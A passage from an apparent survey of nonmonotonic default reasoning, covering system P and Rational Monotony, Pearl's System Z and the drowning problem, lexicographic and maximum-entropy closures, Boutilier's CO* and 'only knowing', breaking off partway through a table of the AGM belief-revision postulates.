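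Or fails if α ⇒ β means "if α is all I know, I may suppose that β". If I knew that the first question on a sealed exam paper was about Napoleon, I would suppose that someone had leaked the paper, and I would suppose the same if I knew that it was not. But I do know that it is one or the other, and that gives me no reason to suspect a leak. Kraus and colleagues reply that cases like this hide a knowledge operator in the antecedent. I suspect a leak because I know the answer, whatever the answer is. If α is "the first question is about Napoleon", γ is "someone leaked the paper" and Kα is "I know α", the premises are Kα ⇒ γ and K¬α ⇒ γ, and Or gives (Kα ∨ K¬α) ⇒ γ. That conclusion is correct, because I would normally know neither α nor ¬α.

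Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter's *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning* (2005) reports four experiments on whether people reason by And, Or and Left Logical Equivalence. It interprets defaults as high but not extreme conditional probabilities and compares people's inferences with the range of probabilities that the premises allow. For And, if 90% of α-cases are β-cases and 80% are γ-cases, then between 70% and 80% of α-cases must be both. The inferences agreed fairly well with such ranges. Relatively few people exceeded the upper limit, although earlier psychologists had often found people rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. These results support the three rules in a form that lets confidence fall with each step, which is weaker than what system P requires. They leave open whether people follow Cautious Monotony or Rational Monotony.

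### From rules to rankings and back

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proved that a relation between sentences satisfies the six rules of system P if and only if some smooth model produces it. Such a model orders its worlds by a strict partial order, so some worlds may be incomparable. Lehmann and Magidor proved the corresponding result for system R, which adds Rational Monotony. Its models are ranked, meaning that their worlds form levels, as in a finite CO-model.

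Boutilier arrived at the same pair of systems from modal logic in 1990. His conditional logic CT4 is equivalent to S4, and CT4D, which adds connectedness, is equivalent to S4.3. We can also define □ using ⇒. The conditional ¬α ⇒ α can only be true trivially, when no relevant world makes α false, because α cannot also be true in a best world where it is false. In the 1990 logics the relevant worlds are the accessible ones, so ¬α ⇒ α means □α. With the 1991 definition it means [all]α, and a rule without exceptions becomes an extreme kind of default. If we keep only simple defaults, without nesting or logical connectives between them, CT4 gives the same inferences as system P, and CT4D corresponds to ranked models.

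Giordano and colleagues offer a simpler translation that relies on smoothness. Their box covers only the strictly more plausible worlds, so a best α-world is one where both α and □¬α are true. A default requires β to be true at every such world. They attribute the greater complexity of Boutilier's translation to his rejection of smoothness. That complexity is useful in cases such as the man who imagines being over seven feet tall.

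Lehmann and Magidor prove that ranked models support no more conclusions than partial orders when the premises are a list of defaults and the conclusion is another default. This holds even though there are fewer ranked models to serve as counterexamples, because any partially ordered counterexample can be turned into a ranked one. Suppose a finite model with a partial order satisfies all the premises but makes α ⇒ β false. It then has a best α-world w where β is false.

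1. Remove every world except w and the worlds more plausible than w. None of the worlds more plausible than w satisfies α, so w is now the only α-world.
2. Arrange the remaining worlds in single file, keeping all the comparisons they already had.

Every premise γ ⇒ δ is still true, because any γ-world that comes first among the γ-worlds in the file was already a best γ-world in the original model, where δ is true at all the best γ-worlds. But α ⇒ β is still false, because β is false at w. A single file is a connected order, so the counterexample works for ranked models too. Boutilier similarly points out that simple sets of defaults cannot express the difference between S4 and S4.3.

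The same idea gives a quick way to show that a default "if α, normally β" does not follow from a finite list of defaults. We write down worlds one at a time, starting with the most plausible. The first world must satisfy the material conditional of every default on the list. We then cross off the defaults whose antecedents are true there, since later worlds may violate them. The next world must satisfy the material conditionals of the remaining defaults, and so on. Every world before the last must make α false and let us cross off at least one default. The last world must make α true and β false.

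Two worlds are enough to show that (s ∧ a) ⇒ e does not follow from our three premises. The first, (a, ¬s, e), satisfies a → e, s → a and s → ¬e. Since a is true there, we cross off a ⇒ e. The second, (a, s, ¬e), satisfies s → a and s → ¬e, and makes s ∧ a true and e false.

The list has at most one more world than there are defaults, so a computer can check it quickly, although finding it may take a long time. Lehmann and Magidor conclude that entailment in system P is co-NP-complete, which means it is exactly as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology. Giordano and colleagues note that the same upper limit holds for system R. If every antecedent is a conjunction of basic sentences and every consequent is a single basic sentence or a contradiction, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

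### Rational Monotony

Cautious Monotony lets us add a fact to the antecedent only if we expected it. Rational Monotony also covers facts about which we had no expectation:

- From α ⇒ γ and ¬(α ⇒ ¬β), infer (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ.

In Giordano and colleagues' example, adults normally work, and it is not the case that adults are normally unmarried. It follows that married adults normally work. This inference requires knowing that "adults are normally unmarried" is false, not just that it is missing from our list of defaults.

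To prove the rule in CO, suppose α is possible and let w be a witness for α ⇒ γ. Since α ⇒ ¬β is false, w is not a witness for it, so w sees a world v where α and β are both true. By transitivity, v sees only worlds that w sees, so γ is true at every α-world that v sees. So v is a witness for (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ.

This proof never uses connectedness, but the definition of ⇒ depends on it. In an order with incomparable worlds, the same definition would keep Rational Monotony but lose And, just as belief defined as [some]□α loses K. Boutilier's definition for such orders, which requires every α-world to have access to a witness, restores And but loses Rational Monotony. A model with three worlds, all satisfying α, is enough to show that Rational Monotony fails.

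| World | Worlds it sees | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | false | true |
| w | w | true | true |
| v | v and u | true | false |

The best α-worlds are u and w, because no world is more plausible than either of them. γ is true at both, so α ⇒ γ is true. β is true at w, so α ⇒ ¬β is false. Adding β to the antecedent excludes u, and no remaining world is more plausible than v. Since γ is false at v, (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ is false. In a connected order, u and w would have to be equally plausible, so v, which is less plausible than u, would also be less plausible than w. Lehmann and Magidor credit a model of this shape to David Makinson.

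Robert Stalnaker described a state of mind with the same structure in *What Is a Nonmonotonic Consequence Relation?* (1994). Suppose we believe that the composer Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. A reliable source tells us that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. One of our beliefs about those two must be wrong, and we cannot tell which, but we still think that Satie was French. Since Verdi may have been French, we can no longer rule out that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. Suppose we then learn that they were. All three composers then had the same nationality, and we no longer seem justified in insisting that it was French, so we have to give up our belief about Satie after learning something we had not ruled out.

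To match the table, let α be "Verdi and Bizet were compatriots", β "Verdi and Satie were compatriots" and γ "Satie was French", and suppose each composer was either French or Italian. In u only Satie is French, in w all three are French, and in v all three are Italian. World v is less plausible than u because it contradicts our beliefs about both Bizet and Satie, while u contradicts only the one about Bizet. World w contradicts only our belief about Verdi, so it is incomparable with u and v if we compare worlds by which beliefs they contradict. The fourth α-world, where only Satie is Italian, is less plausible than w and does not affect the example.

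A defender of connected orders can reply that we were wrong once if all three were French and twice if all three were Italian, so we should go on believing that Satie was French. This is a reasonable way to judge the case, but not the only one, and no connected ranking can represent Stalnaker's judgement. For us to suspend judgement about Satie at the end, w could be no more plausible than v. Since v is less plausible than u, w would also be less plausible than u. But then we would have concluded that Verdi and Bizet were both Italian as soon as we heard that they were compatriots. The disagreement is over whether two hypotheses we cannot choose between are equally plausible or merely incomparable.

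Lehmann and Magidor knew of earlier objections, chiefly John Pollock's, to the corresponding principle for counterfactuals, but thought these did not apply to their own conditional, which makes no reference to the actual world. They favoured the rule partly for economy, since an agent should not have to take back a conclusion on learning something whose negation it had no reason to expect. In an earlier example from Kraus and colleagues, if we expect a party to be great, but not if Peter comes, then we ought to expect Peter not to come. Lehmann and Magidor also cited a representation theorem based on probabilities that may be infinitely small, which always yield relations that satisfy the rule.

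Stalnaker's composers directly challenge the argument from economy, because in that case it seems right to take the conclusion back. Lehmann and Magidor's other argument is about irrelevant facts. If all we know is p ⇒ q, and r has nothing to do with p or q, we want to infer (p ∧ r) ⇒ q. System P does not allow this. Any relation that contains p ⇒ q and satisfies Rational Monotony must contain either (p ∧ r) ⇒ q or p ⇒ ¬r. This is a good reason to want something stronger than system P, but Rational Monotony alone does not license the inference, because p ⇒ q does not entail that p ⇒ ¬r is false. Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure licenses it by adding an assumption about how normal different worlds are.

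Someone who sides with Stalnaker can still accept two weaker principles that Kraus and colleagues also defend. Under Negation Rationality, if we expect a great party, we must either expect one if Peter comes or expect one if he stays away. Under Disjunctive Rationality, if we expect a great party given that Peter or Cathy comes, we must either expect one given that Peter comes or expect one given that Cathy comes. Rational Monotony implies Disjunctive Rationality, which implies Negation Rationality, and neither implication holds in reverse. The three-world model satisfies both of the weaker principles, because a counterexample to Disjunctive Rationality needs at least four worlds.

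### Denying a default

One premise of Rational Monotony is a negated default. A negated default ¬(α ⇒ β) is easily confused with α ⇒ ¬β, but it means only that β is not normal among α-cases, while α ⇒ ¬β means that ¬β is normal among them. Boutilier's example is a door for which neither open nor closed is the usual state, so "normally, the door is open" and "normally, the door is not open" are both false. In the five-world model, "people who are not graduate students are normally adults" and "people who are not graduate students are normally not adults" are both false, since level 0 contains an adult and a child.

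If α is possible, α ⇒ ¬β requires α ∧ ¬β to be strictly more plausible than α ∧ β. Denying α ⇒ β requires only that α ∧ ¬β be at least as plausible as α ∧ β, so the two may be equally plausible. Dubois and Prade had proposed a semantics for combinations of defaults that treats denying α ⇒ β as the same as asserting α ⇒ ¬β. Boutilier objects that this turns refusing to accept one default into a commitment to another.

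If the second premise of Rational Monotony, ¬(α ⇒ ¬β), were equivalent to α ⇒ β, the rule would reduce to Cautious Monotony. All the extra inferences that Rational Monotony allows come from cases where α ∧ β and α ∧ ¬β are equally plausible.

Treating defaults as sentences allows a knowledge base to state that a default is false. In CO, ¬(α ⇒ β) is a sentence like any other, so "it is not the case that adults are normally unmarried" can be a premise. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor instead treat ⇒ as a relation between sentences. Their knowledge bases are lists of defaults and cannot include the information that some default is false.

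### Defaults as rules

All the logics so far treat a default as a weakened material conditional that behaves classically except where exceptions interfere. Delgrande's *Weak Conditional Logics of Normality* proposes treating it more like a rule of inference, which leads from α to β but never from ¬β to ¬α. Delgrande is partly thinking of causal claims, since if rain causes wet streets, it does not follow that dry streets cause the absence of rain.

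Delgrande illustrates the trouble with four defaults about table manners. People normally do not eat with their fingers, but they do when eating asparagus. They normally use a napkin, but not when they have run out. He points out that under rational closure we can conclude that people who have not run out of napkins are normally not eating asparagus, and objects that the two are unrelated.

System P is enough to derive Delgrande's conclusion. People normally do not eat with their fingers, but do when eating asparagus, so they are normally not eating asparagus. By similar reasoning, they have normally not run out of napkins. From these two defaults, Cautious Monotony yields the conclusion that people who have not run out of napkins are normally not eating asparagus. As a statement of what to expect, this is correct, just as it is for people in general. It is wrong only if a default must also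 express a connection between its antecedent and its consequent.

In Delgrande's semantics, α ⇒ β is true if α ∧ β is more normal than α ∧ ¬β, or if α is impossible. Boutilier's comparison has the same form, but in CO a sentence is as plausible as its best worlds, which is why And, Or and the other rules hold. Delgrande instead orders sets of worlds directly. He requires only that the order be transitive, that no two sets each be more normal than the other, and that the empty set be less normal than every other set. Reflexivity and Left Logical Equivalence hold in the resulting logic, but Right Weakening, Cut, Cautious Monotony, And and Or fail.

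The logic blocks the inference about asparagus, but it also blocks inferences that we want. We can no longer derive (s ∧ a) ⇒ ¬e from the premises about adults and graduate students, because they don't relate the set of adult students with jobs to the set of adult students without jobs. To recover such inferences, Delgrande adds a separate, nonmonotonic assumption that a default still holds in narrower contexts unless there is reason to think otherwise.

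## How irrelevant information is set aside

The rules for ⇒ do not allow us to infer "tall adults are normally employed" from "adults are normally employed", although most people would draw that conclusion. Let t stand for "this person is tall". A model with two worlds provides a counterexample. The more plausible world contains a short adult with a job, and the less plausible one contains a tall adult without a job. In this model, a ⇒ e is true and (a ∧ t) ⇒ e is false. The premise therefore allows tall adults to be exceptions, as graduate students are in the five-world model.

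Rational Monotony gives us (a ∧ t) ⇒ e only with the extra premise that "adults are normally not tall" is false, and we would need a similar premise for left-handed adults, adults born on a Tuesday, and so on without end. No rule valid in every model can supply all these premises, because (a ∧ s) ⇒ e has the same form as (a ∧ t) ⇒ e but must not follow. We therefore have to choose among the models of the defaults.

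### System Z

Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) chooses a single ranking for each finite list of defaults. A world verifies α ⇒ β if α and β are both true there, and falsifies it if α is true and β is false. A set of defaults tolerates a default if some world verifies that default and falsifies nothing in the set. The ranking is then computed as follows:

1. Find every default that the whole list tolerates. These defaults have rank 0.
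2. Set them aside and find every default that the rest of the list tolerates. These have rank 1. Continue in this way until no defaults are left. If some are left but none of them is tolerated, the list is inconsistent.
3. Give each world rank 0 if it falsifies no default. Otherwise, its rank is one more than the highest rank among the defaults it falsifies.
4. Give each sentence the lowest rank of any world where it is true.

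Pearl says that α 1-entails β if α ∧ β has a lower rank than α ∧ ¬β. This is the same comparison that defines α ⇒ β in CO, applied to one particular CO*-model.

Take the defaults that adults have jobs (a ⇒ e), students are adults (s ⇒ a) and students do not have jobs (s ⇒ ¬e). The world (a, ¬s, e) verifies a ⇒ e and falsifies nothing, so a ⇒ e has rank 0. Any world that verifies one of the other two defaults without falsifying the other contains an adult student without a job, which falsifies a ⇒ e. Once we set a ⇒ e aside, (a, s, ¬e) verifies both remaining defaults, so they have rank 1.

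| World | Defaults it falsifies | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (a, ¬s, e) | none | 0 |
| (¬a, ¬s, e) | none | 0 |
| (¬a, ¬s, ¬e) | none | 0 |
| (a, ¬s, ¬e) | a ⇒ e | 1 |
| (a, s, ¬e) | a ⇒ e | 1 |
| (a, s, e) | s ⇒ ¬e | 2 |
| (¬a, s, ¬e) | s ⇒ a | 2 |
| (¬a, s, e) | s ⇒ a and s ⇒ ¬e | 2 |

The worlds from the five-world model keep their ranks. Of the three new worlds, the one with an employed child has rank 0 because there is no default that children normally have no job.

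Adding t splits each world into two, one with a tall person and one with a short person. No default mentions t, so both have the same rank. The sentence a ∧ t ∧ e has rank 0 and a ∧ t ∧ ¬e has rank 1, which gives (a ∧ t) ⇒ e. Similarly, tall graduate students normally have no job. If we add the default "tall adults normally have no job", it gets rank 1 and reverses the conclusion about tall adults, so height is irrelevant only as long as the listed defaults give no reason to treat it as relevant.

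System Z also yields conclusions that the three defaults alone do not imply. One is that people without jobs are normally not adults, because in the only rank 0 world where the person has no job, that person is a child. Someone who knows many retired people would want to add a default that blocks this conclusion.

Lehmann had defined the rational closure as the preferred relation, in an ordering of his own, among all those that contain the given defaults and satisfy Rational Monotony. It yields the same conclusions as 1-entailment, and Boutilier credits Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl with the proof. Lehmann and Magidor thought that any reasonable system should yield everything in the rational closure, but might yield more.

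Checking whether a set tolerates a default takes one satisfiability test. Each round of the procedure removes at least one default, so n defaults need at most n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 5,050 for a hundred defaults. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990), note that satisfiability is NP-complete in general but takes only linear time for Horn clauses, which are rules with at most one positive conclusion. Once we have the ranks, a query takes relatively few further tests. The rank of a sentence is the lowest i for which it is consistent with the material conditionals of all defaults of rank i or higher, so finding it takes at most one test per rank.

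### Saying "at most this" in CO*

In 1991, Boutilier justified the result of System Z, a procedure applied to a list of defaults, by a general preference for models in which worlds are as normal as possible. He compares CO*-models that have the same worlds but different rankings. One model is at least as preferable as another if, for every world that has not become more normal, all the worlds accessible from it in the other model are still accessible. If a model ranks tall adults with jobs as less normal than short ones for no reason, making the tall ones more normal gives a preferred model. Boutilier proves that a default is true in all the most preferred models of a consistent list exactly when the list 1-entails it.

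He then expresses this preference in the language of CO*. The default α ⇒ β means that at the most plausible α-worlds at least β is known. A second connective, α > β, means that at most β is known there. It stands for

[some]α ∧ [all](α → (□⁻(α → ¬β) ∧ ◇(α ∧ β))).

The part with □⁻ ensures that no world where α ∧ β is true is less plausible than another α-world. The part with ◇ requires a world where α ∧ β is true to be accessible from every α-world. So α > β holds when α is possible, all the worlds where α ∧ β is true are equally plausible, and no α-world is more plausible than these.

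If α ⇒ β and α > β are both true, the most plausible α-worlds are exactly the worlds where α ∧ β is true. Any fact γ consistent with α ∧ β is true in at least one of these worlds, so (α ∧ γ) ⇒ β follows. For example, a ⇒ e and a > e together imply (a ∧ t) ⇒ e.

This makes γ irrelevant in the sense that learning either γ or ¬γ would not change our conclusion. Boutilier also considers a one-sided notion, on which only the effect of learning γ counts. Someone about to cross a bridge would dismiss the news that there will be no earthquake in the next minute, but would take the opposite news seriously. "There will be no earthquake" is therefore relevant to a safe crossing on the two-sided notion, because its negation is, but irrelevant on the one-sided notion, which fits how people talk.

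We can't simply add α > β for every default α ⇒ β on the list. With our three defaults this fails because a > e would give (a ∧ s) ⇒ e. We can avoid that by asserting (a ∧ ¬s) > e and (a ∧ s) > ¬e instead, but the approach also fails for unrelated defaults, such as Boutilier's examples "if it's raining, I normally walk to school" and "if it's Friday, I normally have a meeting". Adding "at most" to the first makes all rainy days on which I walk equally plausible, including Fridays with and without a meeting. Adding it to the second makes every Friday with a meeting more plausible than any Friday without one. These two results contradict each other, because a rainy Friday on which I walk would have to be both as plausible without a meeting as with one and less plausible.

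Boutilier's solution is to apply > to whole layers of defaults. For our three defaults, his closure adds these statements:

- ⊤ > ((a → e) ∧ (s → a) ∧ (s → ¬e)). The worlds that falsify no default are equally plausible, and no world is more plausible.
- ¬((a → e) ∧ (s → a) ∧ (s → ¬e)) > ((s → a) ∧ (s → ¬e)). Among the other worlds, those that falsify only a ⇒ e are equally plausible, and none of the rest is more plausible.
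- ¬((s → a) ∧ (s → ¬e)) > ⊤. The remaining worlds are all equally plausible.

The original defaults separate these three groups, which gives the ranking in the table. In the example about rain and Fridays, both defaults have rank 0, so the first statement of the closure covers them together. It makes the days that satisfy both defaults equally plausible, but does not require rainy Fridays without a meeting to be as plausible as those days.

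Boutilier proves that a default follows from the closure in CO* exactly when the original list 1-entails it. Inference from the closure is monotonic, so the only nonmonotonic step is computing the closure, which someone has to do outside the logic and repeat whenever the list changes. Boutilier hoped to find a single connective, like Levesque's for "all I know", that would bring this step into the logic.

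### The drowning problem

Let h stand for "this person owns a phone", and add the default a ⇒ h, "adults normally own a phone", which has rank 0. System Z does not yield s ⇒ h, although graduate students are normally adults and we would expect them to own phones as well. The best worlds with a graduate student already falsify a ⇒ e, which gives them rank 1. If she has no phone, the world also falsifies a ⇒ h, but its rank is still 1 because a world's rank depends only on the highest rank among the defaults it falsifies.

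Because graduate students are exceptional adults in one respect, they lose every rank-0 default about adults. Researchers call this the drowning problem. Parent's *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* equates it with what Pearl called the blocking of property inheritance from classes to subclasses.

The problem also arises without subclasses. If it is a rainy Friday and I have not walked to school, System Z no longer predicts a meeting. Even the conclusion about tall adults, (a ∧ t) ⇒ e, no longer follows if we add "adults are normally not tall", which is true on many people's use of "tall". Every world with a tall adult then has at least rank 1.

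Whether this is a fault depends on what a default means. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (1995), distinguishes two readings. On the prototypical reading, "adults own phones" means that typical adults do, so we can infer nothing from it about an adult we know to be untypical. On the presumptive reading, we presume that any adult owns a phone unless there is evidence to the contrary. Suppose adults also have jobs by default, and we learn that some adult lacks a job or a phone. On the first reading we can conclude only that she is untypical, while on the second we conclude that she has one of the two. Lehmann considers rational closure the correct formalization of the prototypical reading. The repairs below are attempts to formalize the presumptive one.

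### Four repairs

All four repairs distinguish worlds that falsify more defaults from worlds that falsify fewer. They differ in how they compare one set of falsified defaults with another.

In 1992, Boutilier combined System Z's ranks with Gerhard Brewka's preferred subtheories. We start from what we know and add as many material conditionals of the highest-ranked defaults as we consistently can, then do the same for each lower rank in turn. If there are several ways to do this, we accept only what follows in every case. Starting from s, we can add s → a and s → ¬e. We cannot then add a → e, but we can add a → h, so we conclude h.

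This method compares falsified defaults by set inclusion, so one world is more normal than another only if, at the highest rank where they differ, the defaults it falsifies are a proper subset of those the other falsifies. Boutilier states that the resulting order is a CO*-model, but this is not always true. Suppose adults normally have a job, a phone and a car. An adult who lacks only a job is more normal than one who lacks a job and a phone. An adult who lacks only a car is comparable with neither. If we count incomparable cases as ties, as Boutilier does, the adult without a car ties with both of the others but they do not tie with each other, which is impossible in a connected ranking.

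*Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (Komo and Beierle, 2020) introduced System W, which uses the same comparison but leaves such worlds incomparable. System W gives the same conclusions as preferred subtheories built on System Z's ranks. Komo and Beierle prove that it satisfies system P and includes every conclusion of System Z. It also adds conclusions about very unusual cases. For example, System Z does not settle whether a graduate student who is not an adult has a job, because both possibilities have rank 2. System W implies that the student has no job, since having one would falsify s ⇒ ¬e as well as s ⇒ a.

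Lehmann and a group including Salem Benferhat, Dubois and Prade independently proposed the lexicographic closure, which compares two worlds by counting the defaults each falsifies. The comparison starts at the highest rank and moves to the next only if the counts are equal. The resulting ranking is connected, so Rational Monotony holds.

Lehmann's example of three musicians, adapted to our defaults, shows why he preferred counting. We learn that an adult either lacks both a job and a phone, or lacks a car. If we compare the sets of missing items by inclusion, we cannot choose between "only the car is missing" and "only the job and the phone are missing", but we can conclude that she has a job if and only if she has a phone. If we then learn that she has no job, we must give up this conclusion, because the other missing item could equally be the phone or the car. This violates Rational Monotony,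 since we had not concluded that she has a job. If we count the missing items instead, we conclude from the start that only the car is missing. Anyone who found Stalnaker's judgement about the composers convincing may well prefer the more cautious answer that inclusion gives.

Goldszmidt and colleagues rank worlds by adding up the weights of the defaults they falsify. They require the probability of β given α to be at least 1 − ε for every default α ⇒ β. Among the probability distributions that satisfy this, they take the one with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread, and let ε shrink to zero. The probability of a world then shrinks like ε raised to the sum of the weights of the defaults it falsifies. If each default has a world that falsifies it alone, its weight is one more than the lowest total for any world that verifies it. A world can verify a ⇒ e or a ⇒ h without falsifying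 any default, so each has weight 1. The lowest-total world that verifies s ⇒ a or s ⇒ ¬e falsifies a ⇒ e, so these have weight 2. The lowest total is 1 for a graduate student with a phone and 2 for one without, so s ⇒ h follows.

With weights, several minor exceptions can add up to a major one. Suppose a graduate student has no phone. A world where she is an adult without a job falsifies two defaults of weight 1, and a world where she is not an adult and has no job falsifies one default of weight 2. The totals are equal, so we cannot conclude that she is an adult. We can in System Z and the other three systems, because no number of rank 0 defaults outweighs a default of rank 1. Maximum entropy therefore loses some of rational closure's conclusions and fails the minimum standard that Lehmann and Magidor set, although Goldszmidt and colleagues say it can be viewed as an extension of rational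 closure.

| Method | Compares falsified defaults by | s ⇒ h | (s ∧ ¬h) ⇒ a | Rational Monotony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System Z | highest rank | no | yes | yes |
| Preferred subtheories, System W | inclusion, rank by rank | yes | yes | no |
| Lexicographic closure | number, rank by rank | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum entropy | sum of weights | yes | no | yes |

All the repairs make the conclusions depend on how we write the defaults down. In an example adapted from Lehmann, we start with "adults normally own a phone" and "adults normally own a car", and conclude that an adult without a phone normally owns a car. The two defaults also imply "adults normally own both or neither". But if we add this third default to the list, an adult without a phone falsifies two defaults whether or not she has a car, so we can no longer conclude that she normally owns one. In System Z, adding a default that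 already follows never changes the conclusions. Lehmann thinks that the presumptive reading makes this sensitivity unavoidable. Goldszmidt and colleagues suggest that it may even be useful, because writing two defaults separately can indicate that the properties are independent.

This assumption of independence can be wrong. From "adults normally own a car", all four repairs infer "graduate students normally own a car". If people pay for their cars out of their wages, this is a poor guess, and it is better to draw no conclusion, as System Z does. Our intuitions about such examples rely on what we know about phones, cars and salaries, which is not in the defaults. Lehmann used meaningless letters in his examples for this reason.

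The methods also differ in how much computation they require. Deciding whether a default is in the lexicographic closure is complete for P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a satisfiability solver. Maximum entropy requires solving a system of equations for the weights, and Goldszmidt and colleagues have a simple procedure only when each default has a world that falsifies that default and no other. Komo and Beierle call System W as tractable as System Z because both orders come directly from the same partition. That comparison takes the list of worlds as given, and the list doubles with every new basic sentence.

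### Work in 2025 and 2026

None of these methods is generally accepted as best, and Haldimann's doctoral dissertation evaluates several of them. In much recent work, researchers state general requirements and check which methods meet them. One requirement, called syntax splitting, is that if a list of defaults divides into parts that share no basic sentences, what we learn about one part should not affect our conclusions about another. The example about rain and Fridays shows that System Z does not meet this requirement. Haldimann and Beierle (2022) proved in *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting* that System W does.

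Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2026), in *c-Core closure and syntax splitting for conditional belief bases*, propose a method that ranks worlds by the sum of the weights of the defaults they falsify, as maximum entropy does, but builds the ranking layer by layer, as System Z does. This gives one minimal ranking. The method avoids the drowning problem, satisfies Rational Monotony and meets a stronger, conditional version of syntax splitting, which also covers parts of a belief base that share some basic sentences.

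Other researchers are extending the methods to richer languages. Casini, Haldimann and Meyer (2025), in *Reasoning in Defeasible Description Logics with System W and Lexicographic Inference*, adapt two of the repairs to description logics, which people use to define the concepts in large databases. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) adapts them to a logic that represents several points of view, and shows that lexicographic closure in this logic needs only a single call to the ordinary algorithm. Rational closure remains attractive where speed matters, and *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (2026) applies it to a family of description logics designed for efficient database queries.

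*Inductive inference from weakly consistent belief bases* (Haldimann, Beierle and Kern-Isberner, 2025) deals with lists that make some worlds impossible, such as one stating that graduate students are adults without exception. Pearl's procedure treats such a list as inconsistent, since no world can verify a default whose consequent is a contradiction. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Welcome to InfOCF-Web* describes an online program that computes and compares many of these inference relations for lists of more than a hundred defaults.

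The right repair may also depend on what the ranking is for. In a 2026 conference paper, Parent returns to the rule that one should not eat with one's fingers, except when served asparagus. If we rank worlds by how well people behave, lexicographic comparison puts worlds without asparagus above worlds where someone eats it with her fingers. This implies that nobody ought to be served asparagus, which is absurd, although it is reasonable to predict that nobody will be. Parent therefore uses Lehmann's lexicographic order to rank worlds by normality and a second order to rank them by how well people meet their obligations. The second order does not count eating asparagus with one's fingers as a violation.

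## All that is believed, and how beliefs are revised

Defaults describe what is normal, but an agent also has beliefs about the case at hand. We can collect these beliefs in a knowledge base KB and join them with "and" into a single sentence. If KB contains only ¬s, "this person is not a graduate student", the agent should have no opinion about whether the person has a job.

The formula B¬s does not yield this answer. It is true of an agent that believes ¬s and nothing more, but also of one that believes both ¬s and e. To exclude the extra beliefs using B alone, we would have to add ¬Bα for every sentence α that KB does not imply. Boutilier uses □⁻ to exclude them all in a single formula:

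O(KB) = [all](KB → (□KB ∧ □⁻¬KB)).

If this formula is true, each world where KB holds sees all the other KB-worlds and no worlds where KB is false. By connectedness, every other world sees the KB-worlds, so the KB-worlds are exactly the most plausible worlds. The part with □ ensures that the agent believes KB. The part with □⁻ ensures that no KB-world is at a less plausible level. If an agent ranked some KB-world as less plausible, it would have a further belief that ruled that world out.

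At level 0 of the five-world model, the person is either an adult with a job or a child without one. Let KB be ¬s ∧ (a ↔ e), "this person is not a graduate student, and is an adult if and only if employed". KB is true at both level 0 worlds, which see only each other and themselves. It is false at the other three worlds, which are the two with a graduate student and (a, ¬s, ¬e), where an adult who is not a graduate student has no job. So O(KB) is true. O(¬s) is false even though the agent believes ¬s, because ¬s is also true at (a, ¬s, ¬e) on level 1. The agent rules out that world because it also believes a ↔ e.

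In CO*, for any consistent propositional KB, O(KB) implies that the agent believes the logical consequences of KB and no other propositional sentences. This is because the agent believes whatever is true at all the KB-worlds, and every CO* model contains a world for each assignment of truth values that makes KB true. In CO, the agent can also believe propositional sentences that KB does not imply. For example, if we delete the child from the five-world model, O(KB) stays true, but the agent now believes a, which does not follow from KB.

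If KB is true at no world, O(KB) is trivially true, so we also assume [some]KB. CO* guarantees this for every consistent propositional KB.

### Defaults about one's own beliefs

Levesque called this idea "only knowing". In *All I know* he also applied it to knowledge bases that mention the agent's own beliefs. This let him reconstruct autoepistemic logic, which Robert Moore had proposed in 1985 for agents that reflect on what they do and do not believe.

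In autoepistemic logic, we can write the default about adults as (a ∧ ¬B¬e) → e: "if this person is an adult, and I do not believe that the person has no job, then the person has a job". Suppose KB consists of this sentence and a. Since B¬e has the same truth value at every world, there are two cases:

- If the agent believes ¬e, the default is trivially true and KB amounts to a. But an agent whose only belief is a does not believe ¬e, so this case is impossible.
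- If the agent does not believe ¬e, KB amounts to a ∧ e. An agent that believes only this indeed does not believe ¬e.

So O(KB) implies Be. If we add ¬e to KB, the second case would make KB a contradiction, so only the first remains and the agent believes ¬e. CO* is still monotonic. The conclusion changes because "KB and ¬e are all I believe" does not imply "KB is all I believe".

Some knowledge bases do not determine a unique belief state. If KB is Be → e, two states satisfy O(KB): one in which the agent believes e, and one in which it believes only tautologies. If KB is ¬Be → e, no state satisfies O(KB), because an agent that did not believe e would have to conclude e from KB, but once it believed e, KB would give it no grounds for that belief.

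Autoepistemic defaults also give no preference to the more specific rule. Let KB contain a, s, the default about adults and the default (s ∧ ¬Be) → ¬e about graduate students. An agent that believes e and an agent that believes ¬e both satisfy O(KB), because each belief blocks the default with the opposite conclusion. With the conditionals a ⇒ e, s ⇒ a and s ⇒ ¬e, by contrast, we can conclude that the student has no job.

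Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, credit Moore with noticing that the two kinds of statement differ. "Adults normally have jobs" is about adults, while "An adult has a job unless I believe otherwise" is about how complete the speaker's information is. The second could be true even in a town where most adults are out of work, if the speaker keeps a full list of the unemployed. They argue that Reiter translated defaults into statements of the second kind and formalized those. CO* can express both kinds, and Boutilier shows that it generalizes Levesque's version of autoepistemic logic.

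### The AGM postulates

An agent that learns something incompatible with its beliefs must give up some of them, but logic alone does not determine which. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, known as AGM, proposed conditions that any reasonable revision should satisfy. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. Their guiding idea is that information is valuable, so the agent should give up as little as possible.

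The table lists the eight postulates for an agent that learns α. The last column gives the reason each one holds if the agent then believes whatever is true at the best α-worlds of a CO*-model. These reasons rely on the simplifying assumption that there are best worlds.

| | Postulate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them | What follows from truths at a world is also true there |
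| 2 | The agent believes α | α is true at the best α-worlds |
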